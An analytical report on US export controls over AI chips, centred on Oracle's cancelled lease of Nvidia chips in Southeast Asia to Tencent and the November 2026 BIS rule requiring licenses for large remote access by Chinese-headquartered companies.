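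To sell even an H200 to China, the seller had to show the Bureau of Industry and Security that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from each shipment. The buyer had to screen its own cloud customers, and the license application had to list remote users from China and seven other places.

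The policy also covered only exports from the United States. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that a chip made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States before it could go to China. According to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chip would presumably incur a 25% tariff when it arrived for testing, or $10,000 on a $40,000 chip.

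BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, even for chips it might now allow them to have in China. This left Tencent with the following options from January until mid-November.

| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy for a data center in China | case-by-case license | presumed denial |
| Buy for its own data center in Southeast Asia | presumed denial | presumed denial |
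| Rent from Oracle in Southeast Asia | no license | no license |

Renting was the only realistic legal way for Tencent to use a B200. For an H200, renting avoided a license application that could fail or take months. The low price of the Oracle lease suggests the chips were H100s or H200s, so Tencent may have rented chips it could also have applied to buy. If so, Beijing's policies and the uncertainty of getting a license explain the lease better than an outright American ban does.

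The January policy shows that when a sale needed a license, BIS could require the buyer to screen or name its remote users as a condition. Oracle's purchases for Malaysia or Singapore needed no license in practice, so BIS had no application to which it could attach such conditions.

### Beijing's pressure not to buy American chips

An American license did not guarantee that Tencent could take delivery. Bloomberg and Reuters reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were steering companies towards Chinese chips and away from the H20, a weaker model Nvidia designed for China. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance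 and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing applied this pressure largely through private instructions, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what Tencent was allowed to buy at any given time. The pressure had not ended by the autumn of 2026, when Reuters cited curbs by both governments to explain why the chips in the Oracle lease were unavailable in China.

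Chinese officials have two plausible reasons for discouraging purchases of American chips. Every order to Huawei or another Chinese supplier pays for the development of better Chinese chips, and a company that depends on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever Washington tightens its export rules. Beijing still objects when Washington restricts sales. In July 2026 it denounced an attempt in Congress to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants to decide for itself how fast Chinese companies give up American chips.

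Leasing abroad avoided some of the pressure from Beijing. The chips never passed through Chinese customs, so Beijing had no shipment to stop, though it could still tell Tencent not to rent them. Tencent could also keep buying Chinese chips for its data centers at home.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would close the gap by adding remote access to that list.

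The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as dealing with computers in the United States, but the definition would also cover a Tencent engineer in Shenzhen using an Nvidia chip in Malaysia. The bill also extends existing penalties to companies that provide forbidden access, which could include Oracle.

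The bill would not ban anything by itself. Commerce would have to write regulations and keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval. If the bill had become law in January 2026, the Oracle lease would have stayed legal until BIS used the new power.

The bill's supporters described almost exactly the kind of deal that Tencent made. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that, under the bill, Commerce could require a license if a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. Representative Bill Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. On this point they agreed with BIS's own opinions, though sponsors have a reason to exaggerate the problem they want to solve.

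The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks legislation. The Senate then sent it to its Banking Committee.

The Senate already had its own version of the bill, which David McCormick had introduced on 17 December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans, McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as backers of the Senate version. Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* last recorded the House bill's status in the summer of 2026, when it was still in committee. The three measures proposed for the defense bill in July were apparently the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security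 Acts, not the Remote Access Security Act.

The Senate does not appear to have voted on either version by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS had acted without the bill and controlled chip shipments according to how data centers would use the chips.

In late June 2026, around the time Tencent probably signed the lease, two House members introduced a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. The bill, from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported their explanation that customers could still rent chips whose sale the United States restricted. Moolenaar is one of the strongest critics of such rentals in Congress, so his description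 of them as a gap in the law is good evidence that they were legal.

### The risks that remained for Oracle

Oracle's main legal risk was that BIS might decide Oracle had known about a forbidden use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, as Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* emphasized. A company also may not avoid learning facts in order to escape a license requirement. Oracle might not have been able to see Tencent's programs, but it knew who the customer was, and Tencent told investors in August that it would use prepaid computing power to improve its Hunyuan models.

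Whether that was enough depends on how one reads the May 2025 statement. Its opening condition is knowledge that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The list that follows mentions only knowledge that someone will train models for a company from China or another embargoed country. Read alone, the list would cover almost any large lease to Tencent, but the opening condition would limit it to leases where Oracle also knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Reading the two together is more natural, and Reed Smith summarized the policy that way. BIS wrote only that training had "the potential" to enable such uses, which is well short of a high probability.

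The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, however, warned that the statement put cloud companies on notice about Chinese customers, and that BIS might in some cases treat them as having known of a violation. For a company of Oracle's size, an investigation would have been costly even if it ended without a penalty. BIS later claimed that some past deployments had already needed licenses. Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable, but it suggests that the caution was justified.

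The question was more awkward because Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Defense Department keeps the list under Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law and added Tencent in January 2025. Tencent called the decision a mistake and denied being a military company. A company can be listed without making weapons or working for an intelligence service if the department believes it contributes to China's military-civil fusion.

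The listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy. Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products or services through other suppliers. The listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop American companies from selling or renting to it. BIS keeps a separate list, the Entity List, which does impose license requirements on shipments to the companies it names.

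Oracle sells cloud services to the Pentagon, and having Tencent as a customer did not disqualify it. The restriction would apply if Oracle supplied the department with something Tencent had made, but under the lease Oracle was supplying Tencent. BIS could still have cited the Pentagon's listing of Tencent as a reason for Oracle to look more closely at how Tencent would use the chips. The listing is weak evidence that Tencent would use them in the specific ways described in the May 2025 statement, because military-civil fusion is a much broader category than military intelligence. The political risk was greater, since critics could point out that a Pentagon supplier was renting 100,000 AI chips to a company the Pentagon had labeled military.

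BIS also warned in its statement that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had broken no rule. A listing would have endangered both the lease and Tencent's hopes of buying American chips for use in China.

Oracle also had to consider that the law might change before it had delivered all the chips. BIS applies its license requirements to each shipment or transfer when it happens, so a contract that was legal in the spring did not guarantee that Oracle could legally deliver chips in the winter. The administration could change the rules overnight because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

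## How the deal was cancelled

On 4 November the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle about the Tencent lease, and that Oracle had cancelled it under pressure from the Trump administration. Reuters could not confirm the story, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions, according to the Reuters report that Business Standard published.

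Published accounts don't include the officials' names, their agency, the date they approached Oracle or their exact words. In raising concerns, the officials may have been threatening Oracle, asking it for a favor or warning it about a coming rule. Reuters wrote that Oracle cancelled after "bowing to pressure", which implies that the officials wanted the lease to end but doesn't show what they would have done if Oracle had kept it.

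The Financial Times had described the lease as signed on 1 October, so Oracle probably cancelled within the following five weeks. The October report may have alerted officials to the deal, or they may already have known about it.

Existing rules still allowed such leases, as IANS's *Oracle cancels Tencent AI Chip leasing deal following US pressure* (2026) pointed out on the day of the news. 信報財經新聞's *甲骨文據報取消與騰訊546億晶片租賃交易* presented the cancellation as a sign of growing pressure on American cloud companies that serve Chinese AI companies. Both 信報財經新聞 and EconoTimes put the number of chips at no more than 100,000. Since two outlets used that wording in November, it may come from the Financial Times' second article, and 100,000 may have been a ceiling after all.

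### The visits from Guangdong

The Financial Times also reported that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Other outlets repeated this, some in stronger terms than others. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) stayed close to the Reuters wording, while others added to it.

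| Outlet | Who applied the pressure | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Business Standard (Reuters text) | top officials in Guangdong | support for domestic chips |
| TechNode | senior officials in Guangdong | support for Chinese chips |
| 信報財經新聞 | senior Guangdong officials | support for domestic chips |
| EconoTimes | senior officials from Guangdong | stronger backing for Chinese chipmakers |
| IANS | senior officials from Guangdong | Chinese chips instead of foreign technology |
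| Stan | Beijing, with senior Guangdong officials making the visit | support for chips made in China |

The officials' request is strongest in the IANS version. Tencent was already supporting Chinese chips by buying them and investing in their designers, but giving up foreign technology would have been a much bigger demand. The officials did not ask Tencent to drop the Oracle lease in any of these accounts.

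Stan's mention of Beijing is an inference, but a reasonable one, because provincial leaders answer to the central government and the request matched its policy. But Guangdong also had its own reasons. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) mentions, so the officials may have been promoting one local company to another.

EconoTimes called the American and Chinese approaches separate interventions. It cited two people for its report that the lease had ended and one for the Guangdong visit. If that reflects the Financial Times' sourcing, the visit is less certain than the end of the lease, but EconoTimes was unreliable on other details of the deal.

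No outlet dates the visits. If they came before the cancellation, they may have made Tencent more willing to give up the lease. But in every account, Oracle ended the contract, and Guangdong's officials had no obvious influence over Oracle.

### What Tencent said on 18 November

Oracle does not appear to have commented since. Tencent came closest to commenting during its results call, when James Mitchell said that it was leaving some prepaid contracts for computing power because of recent changes. The Oracle lease could be one of them, but the changes he meant were more likely the new US rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released the rule on 16 November, two days before the call, and the first analyst asked about it, according to 卫夕指北. Mitchell also spoke of several contracts that Tencent was still leaving, whereas Oracle had cancelled its contract at least two weeks earlier.

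Mitchell's expectation that some prepayments would be refunded is still the best available evidence of what happened to the money. It suggests that at least some suppliers were returning unused prepayments, though Oracle may not have been one of them. Martin Lau called the rule regrettable and said it had set everyone in China back. Neither executive named Oracle in the reported remarks.

### Pressure without an order

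A government can ban a contract, but this requires a legal basis and usually a published text. It can also persuade one of the parties to withdraw, which is easier if that company needs the government for other things. Oracle needed the government in at least four ways, described below. Nobody has reported that officials mentioned any of them, so they only suggest why Oracle might have listened.

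Oracle needed to bring AI chips into Southeast Asia, and BIS could have withdrawn its promise not to enforce the license requirement for such shipments. BIS can also require a license for particular shipments by writing privately to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 and 2025. Either step could have stopped new deliveries for Tencent even while renting out chips remained legal.

Oracle sells cloud services to the Pentagon, which lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, and they have some freedom in choosing suppliers for new work. Oracle could therefore have considered the risk to its federal business even if no official had threatened it.

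President Trump announced the Stargate data center project in January 2025. Oracle is a partner in it, along with OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and the plan was to spend up to $500 billion, according to telecomlive's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data centre expansion plan*. This well-documented tie to the administration, which also involves Oracle's most important customer, OpenAI, gave Oracle a reason to stay on good terms with the president. It is not evidence that Oracle received favors or feared losing them.

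A restriction on remote access was a realistic possibility well before November. BIS had asked the public about cloud customers in 2023, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest chip curbs, according to China Money Network. Because several departments had worked on the text, it was probably well advanced by the time Oracle cancelled.

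If officials hinted at the coming rule, Oracle cancelled largely for commercial reasons. Servers, network and storage for 100,000 H100s would have cost about $4.1 billion at the prices estimated earlier, and a ban could have left Oracle with the hardware and no tenant. Cancelling early limited that risk to whatever Oracle had already bought.

Oracle also gave up little, because the lease offered only a thin profit and rents had risen since the companies signed. It was raising $20 billion from investors that week, a bad time for a public dispute with the White House. Mild pressure might therefore have been enough, so the cancellation is poor evidence of how hard the administration pushed.

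A government can apply this kind of pressure quickly and to a single contract, without publishing a decision that a company could challenge in court. But it binds only the company being pressured. Another provider can lease chips to the same customer, and other companies have to guess which deals are acceptable. Guangdong's officials were relying on similar influence, since a company of Tencent's size depends on the goodwill of Chinese authorities at least as much as Oracle depends on Washington's.

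### The agency, the money and the chips

BIS is the agency most likely to have approached Oracle because it runs export controls. But the Treasury and the State Department were involved in the later curbs, and the Pentagon had its own concerns about Tencent. Which agency acted matters because the administration may have been divided. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing saw divisions inside the administration as a driver of the latest curbs. The officials who approached Oracle may have represented one side of that division rather than a settled policy of the president.

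Tencent had probably paid Oracle at least part of the $2.1 billion upfront sum, but it is much less clear whether any chips were running. If Oracle was crediting the prepayment against the first bills, each month of full use would have used up about $117 million of it, and Oracle would ordinarily owe Tencent the rest.

The cost of termination depends on a contract nobody has published. A company usually has a good excuse for not performing a contract if a change in the law prevents it, but a weaker one if it stops because officials are worried, unless the contract provides for that. Oracle cancelled at least 12 days before BIS released the rule, so it may have exposed itself to a claim.

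The usual measure of damages is the extra cost of a replacement. After rents rose in the spring, that could have been as much as $500 million a year for Tencent, though the new rule would have made a replacement hard to find at any price. Tencent also had reasons not to sue, because it still wanted American chips and a lawsuit could have made public a contract that both companies had kept private. A negotiated exit with a refund seems the most likely outcome, but no one has reported one.

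No new tenant for the capacity has emerged either. When Oracle's earlier talks with Elon Musk's company xAI over a $10 billion chip rental collapsed, Oracle gave that capacity to another customer, Zhang reported for the technology site BTW. Oracle could do the same with any chips it had already installed for Tencent. If it had not yet bought the chips, it had only data center space and perhaps some hardware orders to reassign.

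Oracle's fiscal quarter ended on 30 November, so its next quarterly results will be the first to cover the cancellation. They may show little about it, because the lease was small for Oracle and a refund could be hard to identify among much larger payments.

### The elections and the trade truce

The news came out in a crowded fortnight for American politics and for relations with China.

| Date (November 2026) | Event |
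|---|---|
| 2 | Oracle prices $20 billion of shares and notes |
| 3 | US midterm elections; the Financial Times reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of capacity |
| 4 | The Financial Times reports the cancellation |
| 16 | BIS releases the remote-access rule |
| 18 | Trump arrives in Shenzhen; Tencent publishes its results |
| 19 | Trump meets President Xi Jinping; the rule takes effect |

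There is no sign that the elections influenced the cancellation. Business Standard had published the Reuters story online by about 2 a.m. Washington time on 4 November, after the polls had closed and too late to affect the vote. Oracle must have decided before the results were known. The Democrats' victory did not obviously change the outlook for such leases, because the Remote Access Security Act already had support from both parties.

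The trade talks are more relevant. The United States and China had until 10 January to extend the truce in their trade war, and Trump and Xi were about to meet in Tencent's home city for their third summit of the year. China could also bargain with its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as the suspension was due to expire later in November. These minerals are used in products including chips and military equipment.

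The summit was friendly, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account that China Money Network relayed. But Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington did not resolve the dispute over its latest curbs. The two governments had not finished a tariff deal either, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

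Speed best explains why the administration approached Oracle privately. BIS's public rule was not ready, and each batch of chips that Oracle delivered in the meantime would have given Tencent more computing power to train its next model. A private approach would also have suited the administration during the talks, because it gave Beijing no published measure to protest against. That was probably not the main reason, since BIS released the rule two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen.

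## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The remote-access rule would have required a license for the Oracle lease, regardless of which chips it covered or how Oracle divided them among its data centers. BIS released the rule 12 days after the Financial Times reported the cancellation. Small leases need no license, and BIS considers applications for larger ones case by case, so the rule does not ban leases to Chinese companies.

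The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Its main part is a new section of the EAR, 744.24, that covers data centers with Chinese customers. Another part requires licenses to send AI chips to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere.

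BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to the American Action Forum, a nonprofit that Johnson cites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can change the rule afterwards.

### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on how an item will be used, not only on what it is or where it goes. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip if it knows that a data center will use the chip to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

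The rule covers chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which includes those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and some slower ones. The H100 and every chip Nvidia has since built for large-scale training are well above that threshold. The rule also covers computers that contain such chips and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately, as Morrison Foerster explains.

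A company that knows of a forbidden use cannot escape US control by building the chip into a foreign product. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which can exempt a product made abroad if only a small share of its value comes from controlled American parts, do not apply in that case. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so chips made in Taiwan remain covered.

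The test is what the company knows, or thinks highly probable, at the time of the shipment or transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Oracle could not have claimed ignorance, since it had signed a contract with Tencent. A server maker supplying Oracle might have known less, but after the Financial Times report of 1 October it would have had good reason to ask.

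This design avoids an objection that the trade group SIIA raised in 2024, that cloud companies cannot see what models their customers are developing. To comply with most of section 744.24, a cloud company only needs to know who its customer is and how many chips the customer is renting, and both are normally in the contract.

The customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. The same test applies to Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* listed 22 of them in January 2025, including Russia, Iran and Cambodia.

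The rule applies to Tencent because its headquarters are in Shenzhen, even though its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. It would also have applied if a Singapore subsidiary had signed the lease, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent would still be Tencent. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it also covers rentals through an intermediary, such as Tencent's arrangement for Datasection's chips.

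Under the rule's text, the new restrictions apply wherever the data center is, although Johnson describes them as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. The one probable exception is the United States. BIS describes its target as overseas data centers, and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas has not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in the United States, where the government can watch them more easily and stop them more quickly.

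### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

A data center supplies a "significant" amount of computing power if it gives Chinese customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. That many chips would require 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about one megawatt including cooling.

The limit is low by the standards of leading AI developers. At full theoretical speed, 758 H100s would take 77 days to complete the training run of 10^25 operations used as an example earlier, and considerably longer in practice. A university department or a small company could do a lot of work below the limit, but it is too low for a company trying to release a large new model every two months.

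TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing a customer has done. The law firms describe a threshold with no minimum duration. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for five years without its provider needing a license, but renting 800 for a single day would require one. BIS might interpret "significant" to allow very short rentals, but a provider could not safely assume that.

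It is also unclear whether several small Chinese tenants count together. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to "an entity". BIS uses both the plural and the singular. If tenants count together, a data center with ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 80 H100s each would need a license. Tencent's lease was so large that the answer would not have affected it.

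BIS adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", so landlords cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing chips among them. Linked data centers are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each for a Chinese customer would have a combined 15.8 million TPP and need a license. If the sites were not linked, neither would need a license because each would have only 7.9 million TPP.

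Large cloud companies usually connect their sites, because customers want backups and spare capacity elsewhere. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. That would reduce what counts toward the total but make the service worse. The firm also encourages companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

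### Later changes of use, and recommender systems

Section 744.24 also applies if a data center imports chips for customers in Japan and rents them to a Chinese company a year later. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a license before Chinese customers get access above the threshold, even if that party had no part in the original import.

The rule relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. Giving Tencent control of the chips can therefore count as a transfer even if they stay in the same rack. This lets BIS regulate rentals without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. The approach works less well when a Chinese tenant is already using the chips, because nothing new is being shipped or transferred.

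The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products, posts or advertisements to show. BIS exempted them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Tencent uses such systems in large businesses, including advertising and short videos, and could in principle rent chips abroad for them without a license under section 744.24.

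The exception would not have saved the Oracle lease if Tencent wanted the chips for its next models and agent tools, as ChinaTechNews reported. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same H100 can rank videos or train a language model, and a provider that cannot see its customer's programs has to rely on the customer's word. SIIA's objection therefore applies to the exception but not to the main rule.

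### How strict the license review is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to review applications for remote access case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial when Tencent seeks to buy advanced chips for its own data center abroad. The difference is odd, because BIS said the rule was meant to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. Tencent now has a better formal chance of getting a license to rent a B200 than to buy one for use in China or in its own data center in Malaysia.

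One argument for treating rented chips differently from sold ones is that a provider can cut off a customer, whereas the US government has little control over a chip in a Chinese company's possession. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, as it did in its January policy on sales to China. It could limit the number of chips, require reports or forbid some kinds of training.

But under case-by-case review, BIS could still refuse every large Chinese lease. A provider would also have to decide whether to order billions of dollars of hardware before knowing whether BIS would approve the lease. For a contract like Oracle's, with a thin margin and a long delivery schedule, that uncertainty might be enough to prevent a deal.

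### What the rule would have meant for the Oracle lease

Nobody has disclosed the chip model or the number of sites, but neither would have changed the result. The table uses the TPP of 15,832 shared by the H100 and H200, and approximate values for the two Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates its fastest B300 at about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000.

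| | H100 or H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed the threshold | 758 | 334 | 201 |
| 100,000 chips, as a multiple of the threshold | 132 | 300 | 500 |
| 10,000 chips at one site, as a multiple of the threshold | 13 | 30 | 50 |
| Unlinked sites needed to stay within the threshold | 133 | 301 | 500 |

Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would all have needed licenses even if Oracle had cut every connection between them. With the slowest of these chips, Oracle would have had to use at least 133 separate sites to avoid needing a license. Chips scattered like that would have been of little use for training a large model.

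Newer chips cross the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in smaller numbers. Three of Nvidia's racks of 72 GB300 chips, which have the same processor as the B300, are enough. As chips get faster, it will take less and less equipment to cross the threshold unless BIS raises it.

If Oracle had kept the lease, its position on 19 November would have depended on how far it had got with deliveries.

| State of a batch on 19 November | What Oracle would have needed |
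|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | a license before shipping it for Tencent's use |
| On its way | possibly no license for the shipment, under a 30-day grace period |
| Installed, but not yet available to Tencent | a license before giving Tencent access above the threshold |
| In use by Tencent above the threshold before that date | a license by 17 February 2027 to continue the service |

The grace period covers goods already in transit when the rule took effect, subject to conditions. It would probably not have let Oracle give Tencent use of the chips after they arrived, because that would have been a separate change of use. The new requirement was therefore least likely to apply, at least for a time, to chips Tencent was already using. The published accounts suggest there were few or none.

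Section 744.24 would have applied to Oracle even though it is a US company. The rule exempts US-headquartered companies only from the separate license requirement for five countries. Oracle could still import chips into Malaysia without a license, for its own use or to serve OpenAI, but not if it knew that Tencent would use 100,000 of them.

In August, more than a month before the Financial Times revealed the lease, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that the administration was preparing a remote-access rule. The lease therefore did not prompt the rule, though it may have sped it up. Even if officials told Oracle nothing in private, the company had public warning that the contract might lose its legal basis, which helps explain the timing of the cancellation.

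### Services that were already running

Data centers that supplied Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a data center that files in January may have to stop the service while it waits for BIS to answer.

A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because companies that break export rules normally risk fines or prosecution. The likely reason is the limit on BIS's powers described above. If the chips and their user stay the same, BIS may have no new transfer to punish, but it can stop the data center from getting more chips.

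Losing access to new chips would have hurt Oracle far more than losing Tencent, because Oracle needed the chips mostly for other customers. A small company that has already bought all the chips it plans to buy has less to fear, although it still needs replacement parts and will eventually want newer hardware. The deadline is therefore likely to work best on large companies that rent out chips and are still expanding.

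Because of the exception for recommender systems, if a Chinese tenant uses part of a cluster for recommendations and part for training, the landlord has to work out by February whether the training part alone exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, which the tenant may be the only one to know.

### The license requirement for five countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone not allowed to have them. The requirement also covers transfers within each country.

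The rule excludes companies if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and Japanese rivals in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian neocloud needs a license for a single H100 even if all its customers are Malaysian, while Oracle can bring in thousands without one for customers outside the embargoed countries.

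This part of the rule concerns smuggling more than renting, but the two requirements support each other. A landlord could hide a Chinese tenant behind a shell company, and its supplier might not know enough to need a license under section 744.24. If the landlord is foreign and the data center is in one of the five countries, BIS now receives a license application anyway and can ask who the customers are. The exception for recommender systems applies only to the data center control, so a foreign landlord in Malaysia would still need a license for chips that rank videos for a Chinese company.

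The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions, tighter chip controls and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. It was probably trying to discourage landlords from moving to another country. The data center control already applies worldwide, but BIS depends partly on local authorities to find out who is using the chips.

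### Whether earlier leases had been legal

BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. But according to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies had used remotely. If those assertions are right, some data center landlords needed licenses long before November 2026.

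The best argument for BIS starts with the ownership test from October 2023. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the test still applied in every country outside the United States, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover deals involving Chinese-headquartered companies. If a chip that a landlord buys for a Chinese tenant counts as "destined for" the tenant, the landlord needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

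This argument fits a lease like Tencent's better than ordinary cloud computing, because Tencent would probably have had particular machines to itself for years and had paid for part of them in advance. BIS's May 2025 warning about changes of user also supports the argument, but it concerned only weapons and military intelligence.

But the objections are stronger. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated computing power as a service outside the EAR. BIS also asked the public about cloud customers in 2023, which it would have had little reason to do if the new ownership test already covered them. In its alert, Wiley interprets the November rule as narrowing BIS's old position considerably without abandoning it.

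BIS's own wording also counts against the claim. BIS says it is "establishing new restrictions" and calls section 744.24 a "new control". The control extends the existing ones, so it covers something they did not. The May 2026 guidance also gives BIS little support, because in it BIS discussed genuine data center operators separately from Chinese-headquartered buyers, which suggests it did not treat the two as the same.

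Politicians who said the rule closed a loophole were agreeing with the chips' owners, probably without meaning to, that the leases had been legal, since a loophole is a gap in the law. Representative John Moolenaar said the rule would help close "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

A court would probably reject the argument that every large lease to a Chinese company had needed a license. Someone accused of a violation could point to BIS's published opinions and argue that the government had given no fair warning. BIS would have a better case where the lessor was a front for the Chinese company, or where the Chinese company had effectively chosen, paid for and controlled the hardware. Oracle was a genuine operator with many other customers, so its lease was probably legal even though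 Tencent had prepaid 30%.

The dispute matters in practice because civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction. It could also affect the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal on any reading of the rules. If BIS is right about past rentals, some of the company's ordinary leasing might also have been illegal.

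Companies that rent out chips have few ways to settle the question in advance. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company may be able to get a court ruling only by contesting a penalty. It can also use its comments to ask BIS to withdraw or clarify the claims. Applying for a license to continue an old service is risky because the company would be disclosing past conduct that BIS may consider a violation.

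### Who wrote the rule

In its press statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates White House security policy, with ordering and writing the rule. BIS normally drafts its own regulations. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

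The statement came out during an open quarrel between the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump acknowledged the tension. He suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

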